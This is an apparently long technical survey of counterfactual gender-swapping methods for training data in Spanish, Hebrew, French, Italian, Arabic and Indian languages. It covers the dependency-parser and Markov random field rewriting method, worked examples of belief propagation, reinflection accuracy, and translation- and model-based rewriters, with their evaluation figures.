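Precision alone can make a method look much better than it is. As a baseline, Zmigrod and colleagues wrote simple agreement rules. These linked articles and adjectives to nouns in Spanish, and adjectives and verbs to nouns in Hebrew. In Spanish, 97% of the changes the rules made were correct, but the rules made only 51% of the changes needed. In Hebrew, the figures were 89% and 40%.

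The third number is the share of sentences with at least one fault. In the Maltese corpus, 25.5% of a sample of 200 altered sentences had grammatical errors, which is 51 sentences. Because this is only a sample, it should come with a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.255 ± 1.96 × √(0.255 × 0.745 / 200) = 0.255 ± 0.060,

or 19.5% to 31.5%. A slightly more accurate formula, the Wilson interval, gives 20% to 32%. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many sentences, so 800 in this case.

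The share of faulty sentences means little without a definition of a fault, as two audits of English text show. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* checked 500 swapped sentences and found 22 (4.4%) incorrect. Most of the errors were in pronouns, such as calling the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "she". In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, a single reader approved 40 of 100 decisions by a plain swapping program and 77 of 100 by a version that checks grammar and context.

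English grammar can't explain the gap between 4.4% and 60%. The second audit also checked whether each sentence was factually correct and made sense in context, and it counted decisions to leave a sentence unchanged. An audit should therefore count grammatical errors and errors of meaning separately. Separate counts also show how much a team could gain from grammar-aware rewriting, which can fix only the grammatical errors.

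An audit can improve the program as well as measure its accuracy. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) used rules to change the word order of English and Japanese corpora, then repeatedly had people check the results and corrected the errors. The final precision still ranged from 55% to 96%, depending on the rule and the language. Changing word order is a different task from reversing gender, but both depend on the same kind of automatic sentence analysis.

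### How a model can learn the error

Naive swapping can do more harm to a training corpus than typing mistakes because it makes the same mistake every time. A typing mistake does little harm because the correct form is far more common.

Take a Spanish corpus with 90 examples of "el ingeniero" and 10 of "la ingeniera", and a list that contains only nouns. The copies add 90 examples of "el ingeniera" and 10 of "la ingeniero":

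| Phrase | Original corpus | With naive copies | With correct copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| el ingeniero | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| la ingeniera | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| el ingeniera (wrong) | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| la ingeniero (wrong) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

After "el", a model that predicts by counting assigns equal probability to "ingeniera" and "ingeniero". "Ingeniera" also follows the wrong article, "el", nine times as often as the correct "la". This ratio comes from the original imbalance, so the error is most frequent for the most stereotyped jobs. The two correct phrases, "el ingeniero" and "la ingeniera", still occur in a ratio of 90 to 10.

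A neural model won't follow these counts so exactly, because it also learns from other words. The corpus still has "la" before "mesa" and thousands of other feminine nouns, and most of its sentences contain no swapped noun. Zmigrod and colleagues found nouns from their lists in 20% of Spanish Wikipedia sentences and 7% of French ones. The model might therefore keep the general rule and learn an exception for words like "ingeniera".

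Language models can learn unnatural grammar if it is regular enough. Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch on their altered corpora. These models often learned more slowly than models trained on ordinary text but ended up about as good on some measures. This is only indirect evidence about swapping, because a swapped corpus mixes the wrong pattern with the right one. But Zmigrod and colleagues found that a Spanish model trained on swapped text had learned the faulty agreement.

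## Rewriting a sentence with a parser and an agreement model

A rewriting program has to change the words that agree with a swapped noun and leave the others alone. The method Zmigrod and colleagues published in 2019 uses the sentence's grammatical structure to identify which words to change.

The researchers knew of no collection of paired sentences from which a program could learn the task directly, so their program learns how agreement works from ordinary sentences that linguists have analysed.

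### The four steps

1. **Analyse the sentence.** Existing software finds each word's part of speech, lemma and morphosyntactic tag, and works out which words depend on which.
2. **Change one noun.** The program reverses the gender in the tag of an animate noun.
3. **Infer the other tags.** A statistical model of agreement finds which other words need a new gender.
4. **Reinflect.** A second model produces the form of each word that fits its new tag.

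In the slides for their paper, Zmigrod and colleagues apply these steps to a German sentence, "Der gute Arzt sitzt auf einem Stuhl" (the good doctor sits on a chair):

| Word | Tag after step 1 | Gender after step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der | masculine, singular, nominative | **feminine** | Die |
| gute | masculine, singular, nominative | **feminine** | gute |
| Arzt | masculine, singular, nominative | **feminine** (from step 2) | Ärztin |
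| sitzt | third person, singular, present | none | sitzt |
| auf | none | none | auf |
| einem | masculine, singular, dative | masculine | einem |
| Stuhl | masculine, singular, dative | masculine | Stuhl |

"Einem" stays masculine because it depends on "Stuhl", not on "Arzt". "Gute" gets a new tag but keeps its form, so a program can get a tag wrong and still produce the right word.

A dependency tree shows which words in a sentence depend on which. Every word except one depends on another word, called its head, and a label on the link gives the relationship. In the tree that Zmigrod and colleagues draw for "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto", "El", "alemán", "es" and "experto" depend on "ingeniero", and "muy" depends on "experto". The label for "El" is *det* (determiner, a class that includes articles), and the label for "alemán" is *amod* (adjectival modifier).

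Step three was the new part of the method. The released code, rycolab's *Mitigating Gender Bias by Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, does not perform step one, so its input sentences must already have trees and tags. It includes trained models only for French and Spanish, so anyone working on another language has to train their own.

### Choosing the nouns

Step two needs a list of nouns for people. Zmigrod and colleagues extracted one for each language from WordNet automatically, then removed mistakes by hand. This gave them 259 noun pairs in Spanish, 216 in French, 150 in Italian and 95 in Hebrew.

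The length of the list does not reliably predict how much of a corpus it covers. The 95 Hebrew pairs and the 259 Spanish pairs each matched about 20% of a million Wikipedia sentences. The 150 Italian pairs matched 10%, more than the 216 French pairs. Some of the Hebrew matches may be false, because Hebrew spelling leaves out most vowels, so unrelated words often look the same.

If a sentence contained several nouns from the list, the program made a separate version for every combination of genders. For example, "El ingeniero habló con la enfermera" (the engineer spoke to the nurse) has four versions, including the original:

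| Engineer | Nurse | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| man | woman | El ingeniero habló con la enfermera |
| woman | woman | La ingeniera habló con la enfermera |
| man | man | El ingeniero habló con el enfermero |
| woman | man | La ingeniera habló con el enfermero |

Reversing both nouns at once would add only the last version. Engineers would then be women as often as men, but a model could still learn that an engineer and a nurse in the same sentence have opposite genders. With all four versions, the gender of one does not predict the gender of the other.

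The number of versions doubles with each extra noun, so a sentence with five nouns has 32 versions and one with ten has 1,024. A few long lists of professions could therefore take up a large part of the new corpus.

Some combinations are also wrong when two nouns refer to the same person. "Es ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer) produces three new versions. "Es ingeniera y escritora" is correct, but the other two give one person two genders.

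### How the model scores agreement

Step three compares possible sets of tags for the whole sentence and picks the most probable. It uses a Markov random field, a type of model that scores small groups of variables and multiplies the scores together. In this case the variables are the tags, and the model scores each tag alone and each pair of tags whose words have a direct link in the tree. Zmigrod and colleagues define the probability of a set of tags as

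Pr(**m** | T, **p**) = (1/Z) × ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ),

where the product (∏) runs over all the links (i, j, ℓ) in the tree.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | the dependency tree |
| (i, j, ℓ) | a link from word i to its head j, with label ℓ |
| **p**, pᵢ | the parts of speech of all the words, and that of word i |
| **m**, mᵢ | the tags of all the words, and that of word i |
| ψ (psi) | a score for how well the tags of two linked words go together |
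| φᵢ (phi) | a score for the tag of word i on its own |
| Z | the sum of the products for all possible sets of tags, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 |

The pairwise factor ψ scores agreement between two linked words. When an adjective modifies a noun, ψ should be high if both are masculine singular and low if one is masculine singular and the other feminine plural. When an adverb modifies an adjective, the adjective's gender should not affect ψ.

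The unary factor φ favours keeping each word's old tag:

φᵢ(m) = α if m is the old tag of word i, and 1 otherwise.

The number α (alpha) is greater than 1, and a larger α makes changes less likely. If α were infinite, only the noun from step two would change.

This preference is necessary because the model uses only the tree, the parts of speech and the tags, not the words themselves, so it has no information that "taxi" is always masculine in Spanish. On agreement alone, a feminine article with a feminine noun may score at least as high as a masculine article with a masculine noun. Without α, nothing in the model would keep "un taxi" masculine when the engineer in the same sentence becomes a woman.

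### Where the agreement scores come from

The simpler of two versions of ψ, which Zmigrod and colleagues call linear, is

ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ) = exp( m̄ᵢᵀ W m̄ⱼ ).

Here m̄ᵢ is the tag written as a column of zeros and ones, with a one for each feature the tag contains, and ᵀ turns the column into a row. W is a table of numbers with one row and one column for each possible feature. Each combination of two parts of speech and a label, such as adjective, noun and *amod*, has its own W.

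Multiplying these out adds up some of the numbers in W. If both words are masculine singular, it adds the four numbers for masculine with masculine, masculine with singular, singular with masculine, and singular with singular. The exponential then turns the sum into a positive score.

Training adjusts these numbers to make the real tags in a set of analysed sentences as probable as possible. The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks (corpora with grammatical analyses) that share one scheme across many languages. Articles and nouns nearly always agree in Spanish text, so the Spanish model learns to give agreeing tags a higher probability without a hand-written rule. The Hebrew model can learn subject-verb agreement in the same way.

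The other version calculates W with a small neural network. Different combinations of parts of speech and labels then share some parameters, so rare combinations might benefit from what the model has learned about common ones. In practice this made almost no difference, and the researchers used the linear version to rewrite their corpora.

They tuned α on separate development data instead of training it, trying six values of its natural logarithm from 0.5 to 10 and choosing log α = 1.

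### A worked example with two genders

Suppose that the only possible tags are masculine and feminine, that agreement between two linked words scores e³ (about 20.1), and that disagreement scores 1. The phrase is "el ingeniero", and step two has made the noun feminine. The article was masculine, so with log α = 1 the two options are:

- **Keep "el".** The old tag scores α = e (about 2.7), and disagreement with the noun scores 1. The product is 2.7.
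- **Change to "la".** The new tag scores 1, and agreement with the noun scores e³. The product is 20.1.

The probability that the article becomes feminine is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88, and the program produces "la ingeniera".

With log α = 5, keeping "el" scores e⁵ ≈ 148.4, so the probability of "la" falls to 20.1 / (20.1 + 148.4) ≈ 0.12, and the program produces the ungrammatical "el ingeniera". The output changes from "la" to "el" when log α passes 3, the point where the reward for keeping the old tag equals the reward for agreement.

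If α is too high, the program leaves agreement errors, and if α is too low, it can change words unrelated to the noun.

### Finding the most probable tags

In a longer phrase, a change may have to pass from one word to the next. Take "ingeniero cansado y enfermo" (tired and ill engineer). "Cansado" hangs from "ingeniero", but "enfermo" hangs from "cansado", because Universal Dependencies attaches the second of two joined words to the first. With the same scores as before, log α = 1 and a feminine noun, there are four possible outcomes:

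| Outcome | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ingeniera cansada y enferma | e³ · e³ = e⁶ | 66.2% |
| ingeniera cansado y enfermo | α² · e³ = e⁵ | 24.4% |
| ingeniera cansada y enfermo | α · e³ = e⁴ | 9.0% |
| ingeniera cansado y enferma | α = e | 0.4% |

The correct outcome scores highest, but by a smaller margin than in the two-word example. Leaving both adjectives masculine also scores fairly well because they still agree with each other.

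Listing every outcome becomes impractical as sentences get longer. With just two possible tags per word, a 37-word sentence (the average length in the researchers' test) has 2³⁷ outcomes, or about 137 billion. Belief propagation gets the same answer without listing them. It starts with the outermost words of the tree and works inwards, summing each branch before moving on.

In the example it starts with "enfermo". For each possible gender of "cansado", it adds up the scores of the two options for "enfermo":

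- If "cansado" stays masculine: α · e³ + 1 · 1 ≈ 55.6
- If "cansado" becomes feminine: α · 1 + 1 · e³ ≈ 22.8

These two numbers form a message, and they contain everything about "enfermo" that matters for the rest of the phrase. The algorithm multiplies them by the scores for "cansado" itself:

- Masculine: 55.6 · α · 1 ≈ 151
- Feminine: 22.8 · 1 · e³ ≈ 458

So "cansado" becomes feminine with probability 458 / (458 + 151) = 0.75, which matches the total of the two rows of the table that contain "cansada" (66.2% + 9.0%). A second pass, from the centre of the tree outwards, gives the probabilities for the remaining words. To find the single best set of tags, the algorithm takes the larger of the two terms in each sum instead of adding them.

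The result is exact. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to n · |M|², where n is the number of words and |M| the number of possible tags, because computing each message means comparing every tag of one word with every tag of its neighbour. For 37 words with two possible tags each, that is about 37 × 2² = 148 comparisons.

### Producing the new words

For the last step, Zmigrod and colleagues used a model that Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018) described in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*. It takes the features of the new tag followed by the letters of the lemma, and outputs the new word one letter at a time.

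The model treats each output letter as coming from one position in the input. When it produces "expertas" from the lemma "experto" and the features adjective, feminine and plural, the letters "expert" might come from the lemma, "a" from feminine and "s" from plural. The model adds up the probabilities of all such alignments instead of choosing one.

This input has ten positions and the output has eight letters, so there are 10⁸ (100 million) possible alignments. Wu and colleagues use a shortcut much like belief propagation to avoid listing them all. Given the letters so far, the input position aligned with each new letter doesn't depend on the positions aligned with earlier letters. The model can therefore add up the ten possibilities for each letter separately and multiply the eight sums, which takes only 80 terms.

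Zmigrod and colleagues trained this model only on words that have gender. Its accuracy differed between the four languages:

| Language | Correct forms | Chance of getting three words right |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 98.3% | 95% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 93% |
| Hebrew | 95.2% | 86% |
| French | 93.2% | 81% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. French has four times as many errors as Italian, probably because its feminine forms are less regular. Many Italian adjectives just change -o to -a, while French has pairs such as "beau" and "belle" or "heureux" and "heureuse".

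All four figures may be too optimistic for rare words. *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* (Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty, 2021) points out that the usual tests of such models let different forms of the same word appear in both the training and the test data. A model that has seen the German plural "Kinder" (children) can easily produce "Kindern", the form for another grammatical case. If it hasn't seen such a form, it has no way to determine which plural ending "Kind" takes.

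*Morphological Inflection* (2023) retested four systems on words that did not appear in the training data in any form. Average accuracy fell from 97% to 69% for Romance languages, the family of Spanish, French and Italian, and from 93% to 51% for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family of Hebrew. The best system scored 86% for Romance languages and 80% for Afro-Asiatic languages. The paper recommends reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar words and features, because random sampling tends to fill a test with the easier cases.

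Zmigrod and colleagues don't report how they divided their data, so it is unclear how much this effect changes their figures. The effect is probably smaller than in the retest, because changing an adjective's gender is usually simpler than producing any form of any word. But Wikipedia contains many rare adjectives, and the model probably makes more mistakes on those than the table suggests.

Articles cause a different problem, because their form can depend on the sound that follows. In Italian, "the" is "il" in "il dottore" (the male doctor) but "lo" in "lo studente" (the male student). Both articles have the same lemma and tag, so a model that receives only those can't get both right.

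In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) used the method to make training data for machine translation. They found that the reinflection model was often wrong on articles and similar words, and that it often returned the noun for the person unchanged. They used a dictionary for both instead, and kept the model for words the dictionary didn't cover, mostly adjectives. They also added rules for contractions, such as changing Spanish "de el" to "del".

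### How accurate the rewriting is

To test the whole method, Zmigrod and colleagues took sentences with animate nouns from the Spanish and Hebrew treebanks. Native speakers reversed each noun's gender and corrected the rest of the sentence by hand, which gave 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew test sentences. The program then made the same change to each noun, but it could alter only the gender of the other words, not their number or tense.

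The hand-written agreement rules from the previous section served as a baseline. They use the same model, but with fixed values for ψ instead of learned ones.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low. All figures are percentages and leave out the nouns that the program had to change:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct tags | Correct forms |
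|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, linear | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Spanish, neural | 95.3 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 93.9 | 89.7 |
| Hebrew, rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, linear | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 86.8 |
| Hebrew, neural | 87.2 | 63.0 | 73.1 | 90.6 | 86.3 |

The learned linear model makes many more of the necessary changes than the rules do, but it is slightly less precise. For every 100 Spanish words that had to change, the rules changed 51 correctly and about 2 other words by mistake, while the linear model changed 74 correctly and about 6 by mistake. In Hebrew, the rules made 40 correct changes and about 5 wrong ones, compared with 62 and about 9 for the linear model. The extra mistakes seem worth accepting, since each missed change also leaves an error in the text.

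The last two columns make the results look better than they are. The precision, recall and correct-tag figures together imply that only about 20% of the words in the test had to change, so a program that changed only the noun would already get about 80% of the tags right. Compared with that baseline, the linear model removed about two thirds of the tag errors in Spanish and just over half in Hebrew.

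Recall better indicates how many sentences still contain an error. If errors were independent, the linear model would make all the changes in a sentence that needs three only about 40% of the time in Spanish and 24% in Hebrew. The true shares may be higher, but many rewritten sentences are clearly still ungrammatical. Even so, language models trained on such text showed less gender stereotyping in all four languages.

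Real corpora may also be harder than this test. The test sentences came from treebanks, which contain carefully checked analyses. Software produced the trees and tags for the Wikipedia sentences, and its mistakes can cause wrong changes later. For instance, if the parser attaches an adjective to the wrong noun, the model may leave the adjective in the old gender.

There was no comparable test for French or Italian, but the findings of Naik and colleagues suggest that the agreement model was weaker in those languages. They used the released French model and trained their own Italian one, and found that both rarely marked articles and other determiners as needing a change of gender. They fixed this with a rule that always changes a determiner if it depends on the swapped noun in the parse. A hand-written rule can evidently improve a learned model, even though rules alone miss too much.

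### Changes the model misses

The model misses some changes because of the shape of the tree. In "El ingeniero es experto", the adjective has a direct link to the noun, so the model can change both. But in "El ingeniero parece cansado" (the engineer seems tired), "ingeniero" and "cansado" normally attach to the verb "parece". A Spanish verb like this has no gender, so its tag is the same whether the engineer is a man or a woman, and no information about the engineer's gender can pass through it. α then keeps "cansado" masculine, which produces "La ingeniera parece cansado".

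Naik and colleagues found an error in French that fits this explanation. In "Si le client n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien" (if the client doesn't like the photograph, he pays nothing), the program changed "le client" to "la cliente" but left "il" (he) unchanged. The path between the noun and the pronoun runs through the verbs "aime" and "paie", which have no gender.

Hebrew verbs have gender, so a gender change can pass through them. But recall was still lower in Hebrew than in Spanish, possibly because the Hebrew model had only 5,241 training examples and the Spanish model had 14,187.

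The model also makes errors because it lacks information about individual words. For example, "La ingeniera es una escritora amable" (the engineer is a kind writer) and "La ingeniera es una persona amable" (the engineer is a kind person) have the same tree, parts of speech and tags. If the engineer becomes a man, "una escritora" has to become "un escritor", but "una persona" has to stay feminine. The model must treat the two sentences alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

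Nouns joined by "and", as in "ingeniero y escritor", are difficult for a similar reason. Spanish text often joins nouns of different genders, as in "el pan y la leche" (the bread and the milk), so training does little to make the model match the genders of joined nouns, even when both describe one person. Zmigrod and colleagues also report that the model fails to convert Spanish nouns that modify other nouns or are indirect objects.

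In many of these cases, the model lacks coreference information, which shows that two expressions refer to the same person. An obvious solution would be to link them. In the French sentence, a link between "client" and "il" would let the change reach the pronoun directly.

A coreference link between "il" and "client" would create a loop in the tree, from "client" to "aime" to "paie" to "il" and back to "client". Belief propagation has to finish one branch before moving on to the next, and a loop has no outermost word to start from. Messages would travel round the loop, so the algorithm would count the same evidence more than once and its probabilities would no longer be exact. Zmigrod and colleagues left coreference out for this reason.

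Loops prevent belief propagation from giving exact results, but the junction tree algorithm still gives them. It merges words into groups until the groups form a tree, then passes messages between the groups. For a single loop, groups of three words are enough, which raises the number of combinations per step from |M|² to |M|³, or from 4 to 8 with only two genders. The extra computation becomes an obstacle only when many loops overlap, because the groups then have to be much larger.

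A program could also avoid the loop by using separate software to find that "client" and "il" refer to the same person. Step two can then make both feminine before the model starts, so the model only has to infer the remaining tags and the tree needs no extra link. The same approach would work for "ingeniero y escritor" if the software correctly identifies the engineer and the writer as one person.

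## Rewriting with trained models, translation and large language models

Since the parser-based method appeared in 2019, researchers have built collections of sentence pairs that differ only in gender and trained models on them. Others swap the words in English and use a translation system to produce the correct grammar, or have a language model rewrite the sentence. Some of these systems write fluent sentences in which the gender hasn't changed, which is harder to notice than a wrong word ending.

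### Arabic sentence pairs written by linguists

Alhafni and colleagues built version 2.0 of the Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus from film and television subtitles. They chose 52,000 Arabic lines whose English counterparts contain a word such as "I" or "you", and added 11,240 lines from an earlier version of the corpus. Professional linguists marked the gender of the speaker and the listener wherever the Arabic shows it, then rewrote those lines for the other possible genders. "I'm glad you made it home, mom" has four Arabic versions, because the word for "glad" shows the speaker's gender and the word for "mom" shows the listener's.

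The team removed garbled lines, leaving 58,035. Among those that showed only the listener's gender, masculine lines outnumbered feminine ones by more than two to one. The team evened this out by adding the rewritten lines as new originals, which brought the corpus to 80,326 sentences.

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, used these pairs to train a rewriter. An earlier Arabic system had converted whole sentences letter by letter, and 68% of its errors were gendered words that it left unchanged. The new system splits the work into three steps:

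1. **Find the gendered words.** A version of BERT trained on Arabic labels every word. An Arabic word can show two genders at once, because pronouns attach to the ends of nouns: *amirukum* is "your prince" when speaking to men, and *amiratukunna* is "your princess" when speaking to women. Each label therefore has one part for the word and one for the attached pronoun.
2. **Rewrite each word that has the wrong gender.** The program first looks the word up in the training pairs, together with the word before it. If the pairs don't contain it, a generator based on a database of Arabic word forms produces the other gender. If the generator doesn't recognise the word either, a small neural network spells out a new form.
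3. **Choose the best sentence.** Step two can produce several candidates. The BERT model hides one word of each candidate at a time, measures how well it can predict the hidden word, and keeps the sentence with the highest total.

The researchers scored the output with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision (P) more weight than recall (R):

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

On the development data, the versions compared as follows:

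| Version | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-sentence model | 79.0 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Three steps, lookup only | 88.2 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| Three steps, generator only | 84.5 | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| Three steps, neural network only | 84.6 | 73.3 | 82.1 |
| Three steps, lookup then generator | 88.6 | 85.8 | 88.0 |
| Three steps, all three in turn | 88.5 | 86.7 | 88.1 |

Using both the lookup and the generator raises recall by more than ten points, so they evidently miss different words. The neural network adds almost nothing after that. The researchers also ran 800,000 more subtitles through the system and trained parts of it on the results, but this raised F0.5 on the test data only from 88.17 to 88.42.

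These scores look better than the parser-based method's scores in Spanish and Hebrew, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The Arabic sentences are short lines of dialogue averaging about seven words, while the Spanish and Hebrew sentences are about five times as long.

About 5.5% of the rewritten development sentences contained an error. Two thirds of these errors began in step one, even though it labelled 98.9% of words correctly. The system made 268 errors when both speaker and listener had to be men, and 480 when the speaker had to be a man and the listener a woman. Most of the extra errors came from step one, so the system probably misses masculine words for a listener more often than feminine ones.

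The system's main limitation for counterfactual data augmentation is that it rewrites only words that refer to "I" or "you". It can change "I am tired" but not "the engineer is tired", so it would miss most of the people in an encyclopedia or a newspaper. Extending it would require paying linguists to write pairs about third persons.

### Models that rewrite more than the gender

*The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* reports the results of a competition in which five teams tried the same Arabic task on a new set of test sentences. The best team had an F0.5 of 75.4, against 87.8 for the system of Alhafni and colleagues. Much of the gap came from punctuation, because most teams used models that write a whole new sentence, and these often changed commas and full stops.

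Removing punctuation changed the ranking. The CasaNLP team rose from 55.4 to 87.0, almost level with the earlier system's 87.7. CasaNLP had marked the words that needed changing before giving the sentence to the model. The Cairo team, which came second with 83.8, let its models write new sentences but then copied over only the gendered words.

Both teams restricted which words the model could change. Two other teams fed whole sentences into their models and did worse, scoring 63.4 and 70.2. But restricting the changes isn't enough on its own. The remaining team also found the gendered words first, but its model rewrote each word without seeing the rest of the sentence, and it scored 20.4.

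### Spanish pairs made by rules

Jain and colleagues produced their training pairs automatically. They started with 22.5 million Spanish subtitles of up to ten words and kept those that matched certain sequences of parts of speech, such as a verb followed by an adjective. They then used hand-written rules to change the gender of the relevant words. This gave them about 2.2 million pairs, just over half of which contain two identical sentences so that the model also learns when to leave a sentence unchanged.

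They then trained a translation model to "translate" from Spanish to Spanish. The point of training a model on the output of rules is that it may also handle sentences that the rules don't cover. The table gives the number of wrong words per 100 sentences:

| Test sentences | Rules, change needed | Model, change needed | Model, no change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles that match the patterns | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
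| Company messages that match the patterns | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Company messages that don't match | – | 57.3 | 3.3 |

The model does about as well as the rules on familiar patterns, and sometimes better. On unfamiliar ones it mostly fails, usually by leaving the sentence unchanged. For example, it left "esta es la adecuada" (this is the right one) as it was instead of changing it to "este es el adecuado". When the researchers told the model which sentences needed rewriting, the errors fell from 57.3 to 31.1 per 100 sentences, but it only half changed this example, producing the ungrammatical "esta es lo adecuada". The model also builds words from fragments, so it sometimes produces words that don't exist. It once changed "disponibilidad" (availability) to "emperbilidad".

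A model trained on these pairs also learns the wrong task for reducing job stereotypes. Jain and colleagues wanted alternatives for sentences that don't name the person or thing they describe, such as "Estoy confundido" (I am confused). Their rules don't change a sentence that contains the noun an adjective agrees with, as in "la solución es correcta" (the solution is correct). So "El ingeniero está cansado" (the engineer is tired) would not change, while "¿Está completo?" (is it complete?) would, even if it is about a form or a box.

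The reverse is true of the parser-based method, which starts from nouns for people. When Jain and colleagues tried it on their own sentences, it produced the correct variant for only 1% of them, because such nouns are rare in short conversational lines. A program for a mixed corpus would probably need both kinds of rewriting.

### Swapping in English, then translating

Translation avoids the need for agreement rules or sentence pairs in the target language. A program swaps the gendered words in English, where this is easy, and a translation system turns the result into Hindi or Spanish. This method needs only English text, a word list and a translator that handles the target language well.

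Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, selected 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences containing words connected with India, such as foods, places and religions. They swapped 193 pairs of gendered terms, as well as pairs of Indian first names, and translated the results into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi.

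They then further trained three multilingual models on this text. Training on English alone ran for 50,000 steps with 32 sentences per step. The other combinations of languages had less data, so the models went through it once. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ in every case.

To measure bias, they adapted the test that Webster and colleagues used on BERT. The models completed 14 sentences such as "[name] likes to [blank]" with male and female Indian names. The score is the share of completions linked to gender, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). These are averages over the six Indian languages:

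| Further training on | XLM-R | IndicBERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| English | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The language tested | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The language tested and English | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All six and English | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Swapped English text alone did little for the other languages. Translated text from all six languages helped two of the models noticeably, and Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that languages from a similar culture can help one another. That may be right, but training on six languages also uses about six times as much text as training on one. The study has no model trained on the same sentences without gender swapping, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the swapping.

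Results for individual languages also vary a lot. After training on all six languages, XLM-R's score in Punjabi fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while mBERT's score in Marathi rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Some of this variation is probably noise, because there were 14 sentences per language and only 19 pairs of names in Tamil. In Hindi, the score may also partly reflect grammar, because an adjective in the blank has to agree with the person named. The researchers did not measure whether the models became less fluent, though they warn that translations contain errors and tend to read differently from original text.

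### When the translator chooses the gender

Translation can also undo the swap, because the translator has to choose a gender where the English leaves it open. Alhafni and colleagues give the example "I am a doctor and you are a nurse", which translation systems often render in Arabic with a male doctor and a female nurse. Swapping leaves the English sentence unchanged because it contains no gendered words, and the translation then adds a stereotype that the English didn't have.

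Translation can erase a successful swap. Suppose the English sentence is "The doctor went to his home" and the copy is "The doctor went to her home". In Spanish, both "his home" and "her home" are "su casa", so only the words for "the doctor" can show gender. If the translator uses "el doctor" both times, the two translations are identical, and the corpus gains a second sentence about a male doctor. In Hindi the verb shows gender as well, but the translator still has to infer it from "her". Bengali marks gender in neither its pronouns nor its verbs, so even a perfect translation would give the same sentence twice.

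Alhafni and colleagues measured a general masculine slant in Google Translate by comparing its Arabic output with human-written versions for each combination of speaker and listener gender. They used BLEU, which scores overlap in wording, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The output scored 13.6 against the version with two men and 11.0 against the version with two women. Their rewriter raised these scores to 13.7 and 13.2, closing most of the gap.

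This suggests translating first and correcting the gender afterwards, at least in languages that have a good rewriter, though a team that has one may not need translation. A simpler safeguard is to discard every pair whose two translations are identical. This would catch the doctor example with "su casa", but it would miss pairs where the translator gets the gender wrong in both sentences and the translations differ elsewhere.

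### Repairing swapped sentences with a second model

Other researchers still swap words from a list, but then use a language model to correct the resulting errors. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) did this in English, where swapping had turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters" degrees into "Spinster and Mistresses".

Their program needs only one starting pair of words, "she" and "he". A classifier learns from BERT's representations of these two words to spot other gendered words in Wikipedia, and another network generates a partner for each. The program swaps the words in a set of texts, and the model ELECTRA marks any word that looks out of place. BART, a model that can fill gaps of any length, replaces the marked words. Finally, the researchers train BART on the originals and the repaired copies so that it can rewrite new text by itself.

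They tested two versions, one with this automatic word list and one with the list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The table gives perplexity, measured with GPT-2, and the share of texts whose gender had changed according to a classifier:

| Text | Perplexity: biographies | Perplexity: online comments | Changed: biographies | Changed: online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 69.7 | 0.04% | 16.0% |
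| Word swapping | 43.5 | 76.4 | 98.6% | 79.0% |
| BART trained on swapped text | 47.6 | 83.8 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| FairFlow, existing list | 42.8 | 65.8 | 98.9% | 78.0% |
| FairFlow, automatic list | 39.9 | 64.0 | 98.5% | 70.7% |

FairFlow's text is more fluent than swapped text, and with the automatic list it is even more predictable than the originals. Perplexity should therefore be treated with caution as a measure of quality, since BART may also be smoothing out odd wording unrelated to gender. On the comments, the automatic list also changed the gender of noticeably fewer texts. Tokpo and Calders also tested a set of court cases, but the classifier counted 36% of the unaltered texts in that set as changed, so its results there are of little use.

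FairFlow's more fluent text reduced bias about as much as word swapping did. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise people's type of occupation from the biographies, then compared how often the classifiers were right about men and about women in the target group. The gap was 0.133 with the original text, 0.055 with word swapping, and 0.044 and 0.057 with the two versions of FairFlow.

BART learned the faults of its training pairs, which is a more useful finding for other languages. When trained on plain swapped text, it produced less fluent output than swapping with the word list alone. A Spanish rewriter trained on pairs like "el ingeniero alemán" and "el ingeniera alemán" would presumably learn to leave the article and adjective masculine.

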